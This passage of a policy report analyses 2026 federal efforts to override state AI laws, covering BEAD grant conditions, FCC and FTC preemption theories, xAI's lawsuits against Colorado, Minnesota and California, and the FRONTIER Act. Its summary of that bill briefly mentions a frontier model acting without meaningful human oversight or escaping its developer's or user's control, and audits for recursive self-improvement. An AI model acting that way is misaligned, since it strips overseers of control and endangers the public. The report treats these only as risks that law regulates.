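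Six senators, including Republicans Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, pressed Commerce again at the end of September, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). *Feds offer new agreement framework for states working with satellite providers* (Bamer) reports that in late November Nebraska had received about $57 million of the $405 million it was first awarded and did not know whether it would get the rest. These delays have affected states generally, regardless of their AI laws, so they do not show that NTIA is applying the condition.

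If NTIA applies the condition, states will have a good argument that Congress never authorized it. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let the federal government withhold 5 percent of highway grants from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The Court said such conditions must be clear to states in advance, relate to the purpose of the spending, and not be coercive. Congress had written the drinking-age condition into a statute, whereas the AI condition comes from the president. In a closer case, *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), a federal appeals court held that the administration could not withhold grants from cities and counties over their immigration policies without authorization from Congress.

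Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) similarly argued in Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026) that the executive branch has limited power to change BEAD's conditions on its own because Congress established the program.

States would have more trouble arguing that the condition is coercive. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court found it coercive to threaten states with the loss of all their existing funding for Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, if they refused to expand it. That funding was worth over 10 percent of a state's overall budget. Half a billion dollars over several years is a much smaller part of Michigan's budget.

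The administration bases the condition on provisions of the BEAD statute. The order also requires NTIA to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband construction and the AI applications that depend on fast networks. That explanation could help show that the condition relates to the purpose of the grants, as *Dole* requires. The connection is plausible for a law that restricts how an internet provider uses AI to manage its network, but hard to see for a law that requires a doctor to review an insurer's denial of care. The Senate's 99–1 vote to strike Cruz's provision makes it harder to argue that Congress had already approved this kind of condition, although the vote does not by itself forbid one.

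Beyond broadband, the order directs all departments to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants, which officials have some freedom to award or refuse. A state with a conflicting law could still qualify if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it received the money. Such an agreement could suspend an oversight duty while leaving the statute unchanged.

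### The FCC's limited role

Section 6 directs the FCC, which regulates communications networks, to begin a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would preempt conflicting state laws. It could reduce oversight if it replaced California's and New York's rules with weaker ones, but it could also create reporting duties in states that have none.

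FCC Chairman Brendan Carr told a technology conference in January 2026 that the agency had been directed to open the proceeding within 90 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026* (2026). But the order starts that 90-day period only when Commerce publishes its list, so if the list is still unpublished, the FCC has not missed its deadline.

In September 2025, before Trump signed the order, the FCC asked whether it should eventually preempt state AI laws. It raised the question in an inquiry into state and local rules that delay the construction of wired networks. It relied on Section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets it override state and local policies that effectively prevent companies from providing telecommunications services.

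Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to the FCC's inquiry in December. Two of them, from Tennessee and Utah, were Republicans. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) quotes their warning that if Section 253 covered decisions made by software, the FCC could "regulate the entire economy, from self-driving cars to the practice of law". Cozen O'Connor's *Bipartisan AGs Urge FCC To Refrain From Preempting State AI Laws* (2026) reports that they also argued the inquiry was too vague to support any agency action.

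INCOMPAS, a trade association that supported the inquiry, replied that the FCC was considering something narrower than regulating AI models in general. INCOMPAS wanted the agency to look at state laws that limit the use of AI in managing networks, preventing fraud or automating permits. Section 253 fits those laws better, since a state that stopped a carrier from using AI to route traffic might hinder its service. The same argument would not help the FCC preempt a law on companion chatbots or hiring software. In June 2026 the FCC advanced a proposal on deadlines for local permits, the inquiry's main concern, but it does not appear to have acted against any state AI law.

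### The FTC's theory that state laws can require deception

The FTC has to explain when the FTC Act preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. Section 5 of that act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The commission missed its March deadline, then voted 2–0 on July 1 to propose a policy statement and accepted comments until July 31. It does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

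Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains the commission's reasoning. Companies market AI systems as tools for solving problems, so consumers reasonably expect the most accurate answers the systems can give. The FTC cites one developer's finding that consumers accept answers without further checking more than 90 percent of the time. A company therefore deceives consumers if it secretly trains a model for an aim other than accuracy, such as correcting what it regards as historical injustices. The company's motive doesn't matter, so doing this could be deceptive even if a state law required it. Ordinary model errors do not count as deception.

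The FTC then argues for conflict preemption, because a company can't obey both Section 5 and a state law that requires it to deceive its customers. The FTC says such a law "obviously conflicts" with Section 5's purpose of protecting consumers, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*.

The commission weakens this argument by allowing disclosure. According to a summary of the notice reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company may avoid deceiving people by describing its model's aims truthfully. Colorado's 2024 act did not require secrecy, and it made developers tell their customers how they had tested for bias. A company that adjusted its software to avoid discrimination and said so could probably have complied with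 both the Colorado act and Section 5. The FTC might still argue that a state law obstructs Section 5's purpose, but it would then have to explain what harm to consumers remained after the disclosure.

The commission's main example was also out of date. The FTC (2026) said in its press release that Colorado's act "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models". Governor Polis had signed a replacement for the act seven weeks earlier, and Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that the federal proposal centered on rules Colorado had already repealed. The summary of the notice mentions the "recently revised" act, but companies can meet the revised requirements without changing a model's output. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, concluded that the commission had made no meaningful case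 for implied preemption.

Critics also dispute what consumers expect. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that reasonable people expect companies to obey the law and not to discriminate against them, so complying with a state anti-bias law does not mislead anyone. EPIC points to the FTC's own 2023 complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which faulted the company for failing to test its facial recognition system for accuracy. The commission found that the system especially harmed Black, Asian, Latino and women customers, so making it more accurate would also have made it less biased.

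A bank that buys software to predict loan defaults would want to know if the developer had adjusted the scores to make approval rates more equal. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees with the FTC that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when its aims differ materially from what they expect. But he objects that other parts of the proposal depart from the agency's established approach. His position supports a duty to disclose such adjustments, which is much easier to defend than preempting the state law that led to them.

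Even a final statement would have little power to preempt state law. Jung (2026) points out in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* that Section 5 has no express preemption clause and does not occupy the field, since every state has its own consumer-protection law and the FTC often works with states to enforce these laws. He argues that the commission would need to issue a formal rule, under more demanding procedures than most agencies follow. Jung also relies on the presumption against preemption, which courts apply inconsistently, but his points about Section 5 do not depend on it.

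The Supreme Court considered a similar agency claim in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). The Food and Drug Administration had declared that its approval of drug labels preempted state lawsuits over inadequate warnings. The Court refused to defer to that view, partly because the agency had not given states and others a chance to comment on it. The FTC has invited comments, but judges would still decide for themselves whether its reasoning was persuasive.

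The proposal could matter more as federal regulation. Moriarty calls its theory of deception "fairly aggressive" because it would let the FTC pursue companies over how they design and train their models. An order meant to reduce the burden on AI companies could therefore bring them closer federal scrutiny. This prospect worries groups with different politics. The ACLU (2026) and ICLE, a research center that applies economics to law, both raised the First Amendment in their comments, and the ACLU argued that some uses of AI are protected speech or editorial activity. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations asked the commission to withdraw the statement.

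### The White House and Utah's HB 286

The White House also tried to stop a state bill from becoming law. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, would have required developers of large frontier models to publish plans for public safety and child protection, assess risks, report certain safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. A Utah House committee approved the bill in late January 2026.

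In February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-page memo saying it was "categorically opposed to Utah HB 286" and calling the bill "unfixable". Roll Call, which obtained the memo, reported that it gave no legal reasons. The White House did not propose amendments that would have made the bill acceptable, even though child protection is one of the subjects Trump had exempted from his proposed federal law.

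Fiefia withdrew the bill later that year and plans to reintroduce it next session, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The memo may have contributed to the withdrawal, but the timing alone does not prove it. Fiefia supports a national framework and thinks Congress should write it.

This kind of lobbying needs no authority from Congress or approval from a court. A federal official can urge a state legislator to drop a bill, just as a company can. Such lobbying can also block an oversight duty without leaving much evidence, since a tracker would list HB 286 among the many bills that failed.

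### Should the administration have waited for Congress?

The administration argues that it should act before Congress does because companies have to comply with state laws while Congress debates. Trump argues in the order that the most onerous laws could stifle innovation before a national standard exists. Carr made the same argument for small companies, saying, "You can't ask a startup to hire 50 lawyers just to deploy a product." He also cited the more than 1,200 AI bills introduced in 2025, but most never became law, and few of the laws that passed placed specific duties on private companies.

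EPIC replies that the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, and that the administration is using executive orders and policy statements to get around Congress's failure to pass a moratorium. This objection is strong against the funding condition and the FTC's preemption theory, since both would put new pressure on states without a new statute. It is weaker against the task force, because the Justice Department does not need a new statute to challenge a state law as unconstitutional, and a judge can reject the challenge.

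| Instrument | Legal basis claimed | Effect by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | Constitutional limits on state regulation of interstate commerce, existing federal regulations, or any other ground | Created January 9; Justice Department supported xAI's suit against Colorado |
| Commerce list of onerous laws | Commerce Secretary's existing authority under communications law | Due March 11; apparently unpublished |
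| Condition on BEAD funds | Provisions of the BEAD statute on the use of grants | No condition issued; no reported refusal of money over an AI law |
| FCC disclosure standard | None named in the order; the FCC's separate 2025 inquiry cited Section 253 of the Communications Act | No deadline until Commerce publishes its list; no standard adopted |
| FTC policy statement | Section 5 of the FTC Act and conflict preemption | Proposed July 1; apparently not final |
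| White House memo on Utah's HB 286 | None needed for lobbying | Sponsor withdrew the bill; the memo's influence is unproven |

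## What have the courts been asked to decide?

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, challenged AI laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota between late 2025 and July 2026, arguing that each law violated the Constitution. By early December 2026, none of the cases had produced a final decision on that question. Colorado's attorney general had agreed to a court order that kept him from enforcing the state's act, and an appeals court had blocked Minnesota's law without explaining why. California's law stayed in force after a judge refused to block it.

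### Colorado replaces the law during the suit

xAI sued on April 9, 2026, to stop Attorney General Phil Weiser from enforcing the 2024 act, which was then due to start on June 30. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, which reproduces the docket, counts six claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, the Due Process Clause and the Equal Protection Clause. Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. He had little choice. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal government may intervene in an equal-protection case whenever the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes this as the administration's first move in court against a state's power to regulate AI.

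All three parties then asked the court to suspend the case because legislators might soon replace the act. On April 27 Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed, because a pause would save money and nobody objected. He did not assess xAI's constitutional claims. His order bars Weiser from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the suit continues. xAI must request that injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the act or its replacement. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington policy group, blamed Colorado officials for deciding "once again" to delay protecting people, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026).

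The order also covers any replacement law enacted in the same session, so it applied to SB 26-189 once Governor Polis signed that bill in May. The order's ban on enforcement extends beyond xAI and appears to protect every company.

Colorado adopted its rules on November 19, and they become final 20 days after publication, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. If xAI's 28 days to file run from the adoption date, its deadline is December 17. If they run from the date the rules become final, it has until at least January 6, 2027. Either way, the new act, which only the attorney general can enforce, will probably take effect on January 1 with the order still in place. Under the rules, a company that refuses a human review as commercially unreasonable must support the refusal with specific evidence. A company that ignored this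 requirement in early January would probably face no penalty, then or later.

The replacement act, SB 26-189, may also end much of xAI's case. Federal courts decide only live disputes, so a challenge to a law usually becomes moot when the legislature repeals that law. EPIC noted that SB 26-189 removes many of the disputed provisions and could make some or all of the claims moot. The equal-protection claims are the most likely to become moot, because the new act contains no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Objections to required notices or to the act's reach beyond Colorado could survive, and Chung's order allows xAI to amend its complaint.

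The suit alone does not explain the rewrite, because Governor Polis's work group had published a proposed amendment about three weeks before xAI sued.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools

Unlike most deepfake laws, Minnesota's HF 1606 applies to the companies that supply the tools. According to The Straits Times' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit*, it bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users alter a photo of an identifiable person to create a realistic image of an intimate body part not shown in the original. Civil penalties can reach $500,000, and victims can sue for damages. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, and only one House member voted against it.

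xAI sued over a Minnesota AI law on July 27, 2026, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page on AI Challenge Watch, a site that tracks lawsuits against state AI laws. The company asked for emergency relief on July 29, three days before the law took effect. Judge Donovan Frank of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota denied the request on July 31, nearly three months after the governor signed the law. He reasoned that a company facing immediate harm would not have waited so long.

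On September 4 Frank also refused a preliminary injunction. He cited the delay and found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm (harm that a later judgment could not repair) and that the public interest weighed "steeply" in the state's favor. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office had argued that xAI claimed only financial harm, and little of it. xAI had already modified Grok's image tools for users in Minnesota, according to eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. Frank did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment.

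The Eighth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, took the opposite course on October 2. It granted xAI an injunction for the duration of the appeal in one sentence that gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. In February, however, the same court had upheld the refusal of an injunction against Minnesota's 2023 law on election deepfakes because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask for one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The judges may have thought xAI's three-month delay excusable, or found its free-speech claim strong enough to outweigh the delay. Courts normally consider a party's chance of success before granting this kind of order, so the injunction is a mild sign in xAI's favor, but the appeal was still pending.

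News reports describe the whole law as on hold, though xAI originally asked Frank only to stop the state from enforcing it against xAI. If the appeals court granted only that, Minnesota could still enforce the law against other companies. An injunction against the attorney general also would not ordinarily prevent victims from filing their own suits.

The Justice Department played a smaller part in this case than in Colorado. AI Challenge Watch lists only First Amendment theories, so the department had no automatic right to intervene. It instead filed a statement of interest, which lets the government comment without becoming a party. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* reports that the department took no side on the injunction. The department argued that Minnesota's definition of an intimate part was broader than the federal one and would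 cover a generated image of "a shirtless man in a swimming pool", as quoted in Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). That difference does not establish preemption, because states may usually forbid more than Congress does unless Congress has set a ceiling or the two laws conflict.

### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of the datasets used to build them. According to the IAPP, xAI sued shortly before the law took effect on January 1, 2026, alleging that it violates the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments.

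Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction in early March. He agreed that xAI could sue, partly because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against the company, the marketing news site PPC Land reported. But he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets. To succeed, it had to show that the particular information it would disclose was valuable because competitors did not know it. Instead, the company relied on what Bernal called "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

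The ruling is more informative than Frank's because Bernal considered the strength of the constitutional claims. But according to a commentary on Mondaq, he did not declare the law constitutional, and xAI could still win with better evidence. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California.

That appeal could also affect California's frontier-model law, which likewise works mainly by making developers publish information. If the Ninth Circuit held that a state may not require even a high-level summary, developers would have a strong argument against having to publish safety frameworks. If it upheld Bernal's order only because xAI's evidence was weak, the decision would settle little.

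### Is a model's output protected speech?

In the Colorado case, xAI argued that the state would force it to change Grok's training, standing instructions and answers to fit the state's views on contested subjects. The company relied on two Supreme Court decisions (Cahill, 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites with messages she disagreed with. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it recognized that social media companies engage in expression when they choose and arrange users' posts according to their own standards.

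Neither case involved machine-written text. The argument for protection is that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and write instructions for a model, and that the model's answers reflect those choices. xAI also argued that users have their own right to receive information, which would apply even if a chatbot's answer were nobody's speech. But developers do not write each answer and often cannot predict it. The Court in *Moody* also expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave online.

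Colorado had filed no answer by mid-November, but it could argue that its 2024 act regulated conduct rather than speech. The act applied to systems that were a substantial factor in decisions such as hiring and lending. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without becoming a law about speech. That reasoning fits software that scores job applicants well, but a state would have a much weaker case if it tried to control how Grok answers a question about the history of racism.

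In Minnesota, the parties disputed how many lawful images the ban would cover. xAI argued that the law could restrict protected expression and some consensual images, and could make a company liable for what users created despite its safeguards. The state replied that xAI was attacking the whole law before anyone had enforced it. Under *Moody*, a challenger to a whole law must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued in its response that xAI had effectively conceded that many applications were valid. Minnesota also moved to dismiss the suit, partly on the ground that xAI could not assert its users' rights, according to Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI's Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026).

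Disclosure laws raise a different issue because they require the company to speak, rather than restricting the model's answers. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require a business to give customers purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services, if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that the free-speech organization filed in support of California's law. In the brief, the institute argues that AI companies control what the public can learn about their systems, and that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

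The more judgment a disclosure requires, the harder it is to defend as purely factual. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A list of datasets is closer to plain fact. Colorado's old requirement that developers describe how they managed the risk of algorithmic discrimination was more vulnerable, because companies and the state might disagree about what counts as discrimination. A frontier developer's assessment of catastrophic risk also involves judgment, though the developer can use its own definitions and methods for much of it.

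### Laws that reach beyond the state

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred that this grant of power also limits the states when Congress has not acted. This limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly prevents states from favoring their own businesses. xAI's argument in Colorado did not require proof of such favoritism. The company objected that the act would apply to any system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer worked, according to the National Law Review. xAI is based in California and has no offices in Colorado.

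*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument difficult. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. Producers argued that the law would change farming nationwide. The Supreme Court upheld it and rejected the idea that practical effects in other states make a state law almost automatically invalid. Colorado could similarly argue that its act treated local and outside companies the same and protected people in Colorado.

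A state still may not directly control transactions that take place entirely elsewhere. In June 2025 the Eighth Circuit upheld an injunction against a Minnesota law on generic drug prices because the law probably regulated sales "wholly outside of Minnesota", as Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Upholds Pause on Minnesota Generic Drug Law* (2025) reported. That ruling does not bind courts in Colorado, and a law about decisions affecting Colorado residents is easier to defend than one about sales between companies in other states.

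xAI also relied on the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under *Pike*, a law that treats local and outside businesses equally is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The justices disagreed in *Ross* about how to apply the test, but most of them kept it. xAI claimed that it might have to retrain its models for the whole country to satisfy Colorado, whose benefits it called speculative.

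The strength of that claim depends on whether a company can change a product for one state. xAI's changes to Grok for users in Minnesota show that it can change some features this way. Blocking a type of image by location is much easier than retraining a model to reduce bias, though a developer might adjust a hiring tool for one state's customers without retraining the underlying model. No court has tested the evidence on either point.

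### Equal protection and bias rules

The December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department's task force to consider arguments about interstate commerce and preemption. The department's complaint in Colorado instead relies entirely on the Equal Protection Clause, which restricts a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex.

The department claims that Colorado compelled discrimination. The 2024 act required companies to guard against both intentional bias and unlawful differences in impact between groups. According to the department, a company worried about liability would adjust its software by race or sex until the disparities disappeared. In hiring, where choosing one applicant means rejecting another, the company would then be deliberately discriminating against someone else.

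The complaint also challenges an exemption in the act. The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The department, like xAI, argues that the exemption authorized unequal treatment without the strong justification the Constitution requires.

Colorado could answer that the act required reasonable care, not equal results, and that companies can often reduce disparities without considering anyone's race or sex. For example, if a hiring tool rejects applicants with employment gaps, and this excludes more women without predicting job performance, the employer can drop that factor for everyone. Adding points to women's scores, by contrast, would take sex into account. The department's argument is strongest where no neutral change would reduce the disparity,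 and how often that happens is a factual question.

The exemption was harder to defend because its text favored one purpose for treating groups differently. A state could answer that the exemption only limited the act's scope and that other discrimination laws still applied. But legislators could have avoided the argument by deleting the exemption and keeping the impact assessments.

The compelled-discrimination theory could have consequences well beyond AI. Federal employment law has long prohibited some practices that disproportionately exclude one group, even without discriminatory intent. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that courts would eventually have to decide whether such rules are consistent with equal protection. If the department won on this theory, states could struggle to require companies to correct biased software, and perhaps even to act on the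 results of a bias audit.

### Has a court found a state AI law preempted?

At least one court has found a state AI law preempted, but under a statute much older than the current campaign against such laws. In August 2025 a federal judge in California held that Section 230 preempted the state's AB 2655, which required large online platforms to remove or label certain deceptive election deepfakes. Section 230, enacted in 1996, protects platforms from liability for much of what their users post. The ruling therefore matters most for laws that require platforms to police users' content.

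The federal actions that followed Trump's order had produced no comparable ruling. At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still listed it as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a court decision before Congress passed a law.

| State law | Main grounds of challenge | Latest known ruling | Effect on enforcement |
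|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act and its replacement | First Amendment, Commerce Clause, due process, equal protection | Agreed pause, April 2026 | Attorney general may not start cases |
| Minnesota's ban on nudification tools | First Amendment | Injunction during appeal, October 2026 | Blocked, at least against xAI |
| Minnesota's election-deepfake law | First Amendment | Refusal of an injunction upheld, February 2026 | State may enforce it |
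| California's AB 2013 on training data | First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments | Injunction refused, March 2026 | State may enforce it |
| California's AB 2655 on election deepfakes | Section 230 and First Amendment | Held preempted, August 2025 | Blocked |

What legislators can do after a court blocks a state law depends on why the court blocked it, so a tracker that marked all the blocked laws as "preempted" would hide their options. Congress can reverse a finding of preemption by changing the federal statute. It can also authorize state laws that would otherwise violate the dormant Commerce Clause. It cannot override the First Amendment or the guarantee of equal protection, which also restrict federal laws. If a court held that a state's safety-report requirement violated developers' free-speech rights, a national reporting rule could face the same objection.

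## What would the federal bills of 2026 take from the states?

The leading federal AI bill of 2026 would have overridden less state law with each revision. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. The July version would have barred them only from adding certain duties on catastrophic risk, and in November its Democratic sponsor proposed leaving stricter state laws in place. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, all three versions would have put federal duties on developers. By early December, neither chamber had passed any of them.

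### The March framework and the June draft

The White House published its legislative framework on March 20. It called on Congress to adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard", Broadband Breakfast reported. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* describes the framework as a template for legislation, so it had no legal force. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

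On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April, had persuaded her to join him.

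For three years, the draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, such as training it, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. States could still have regulated how companies offer and use AI, and could have enforced general laws. The 2025 moratorium was much broader because it also covered laws on how people use AI. But many state laws deal with both development and use. Bullock notes that no existing preemption statute contains the phrase "specifically regulating". Courts would have had no firm precedent for deciding which laws the draft covered.

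In return, the draft placed federal duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had to publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, they would also have had to hire a federally licensed auditor, called an independent verification organization, every six months. The auditor would have checked whether the company followed its framework and whether it was good enough.

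The draft put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, in charge of licensing auditors. It authorized $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, compared with a current budget of $15 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate law.

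Trahan's office said the three-year limit on preemption would force Congress to return to the subject. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the federal transparency and audit duties would expire at the same time. However, the question-and-answer document and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* apply the limit only to preemption. If both expired, developers would have no federal duties after three years, and the states would have to resume work they had been forced to stop.

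### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. Obernolte introduced the safety provisions on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, according to The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) replaces the June preemption clause with Section 9(b), under which states may not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

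- disclosures about catastrophic risk
- outside audits and verification related to catastrophic risk
- reports to government about safety or security incidents

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets.

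The savings clause, Section 9(c), protects four kinds of state law. States could keep general laws that do not target AI developers, laws that protect minors from harm caused by using AI, and rules for their own purchase and use of AI. They could also regulate deployers and users, as long as those rules do not impose duties on developers about how to build, test or release models. Section 9 has no expiry date.

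The federal duties increase with a developer's size. The two upper classes depend on revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months.

| Class of developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or begun to | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
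| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports on the adequacy of safety measures at least every six months |

Some duties are stricter than California's. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. The June draft had a 15-day deadline, so it would have slowed reporting for companies covered by the 72-hour rules in New York and Illinois.

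The bill would also let the secretary of commerce stop a company from developing, deploying or internally using a model. None of the three state frontier laws appears to give officials that power. The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days after making a preliminary finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violated an order could go to prison.

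These orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. According to Bullock, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. He objected that officials had improvised with powers designed for other purposes and that the company had no due process. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify a provisional order, and could challenge a final order in court.

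A new under secretary of commerce would write the detailed rules and license the verifiers. The sponsors' summary lists no funding for that work, and the bill's fees on large developers would cover only the registry. The June draft was more realistic about money, because specialists who can evaluate a frontier model could earn far more at the companies they would check.

### The November rewrite and the rival bills

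On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that calls for floor preemption, so state laws more protective than the federal bill would remain in force. Politico reported that the revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build its own successors with few people involved). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

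A floor gives developers much less than the July clause does. They would have to obey the federal rules anyway, so preempting weaker state laws would save them little beyond duplicate paperwork. They would still have to follow the strictest state's law, which is the main complaint of those who want one national rule. That probably makes the revised bill harder for Republicans to support, although Obernolte has not publicly given this as his reason.

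Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, the best-known rival, also aims to create a national AI framework. The Future of Privacy Forum counts five major bills on chatbots: the CHAT Act, the GUARD Act, the SAFE BOTs Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report serious dangers even when their company has broken no law. Bullock considers it stronger than the whistleblower section of the June draft, which protected only people who reported violations of federal law. The July bill's summary mentions no whistleblower protections, but Section 9(b) does not list the subject either, so California's and Illinois's protections should survive.

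### Three state duties under four texts

The table shows how each federal text would affect three state requirements: California's training-data summary (AB 2013), Illinois's yearly audit of large frontier developers, and New York's ban on companion chatbots that flatter children or claim to have emotions. The Illinois and New York laws date from 2026, so the first row shows how the moratorium would have affected laws like them.

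| Federal text | Would California's data summary survive? | Would Illinois's audit survive? | Would New York's chatbot rule survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium, as struck by the Senate | No, if the state took the federal money | No, if the state took the money | No, if the state took the money |
| June 2026 draft | No, according to Trahan's office | Probably not; a federal audit every six months would replace it | Unclear |
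| FRONTIER Act, July | Probably | Probably not; a yearly federal audit would replace it | Yes |
| November rewrite | Probably | Unclear | Yes, if the July savings clause remains |

The moratorium offered the least protection because none of the three duties fit its exceptions. The compromise that Blackburn abandoned might have exempted New York's rule as a child-safety law, but only if the rule passed the burden test.

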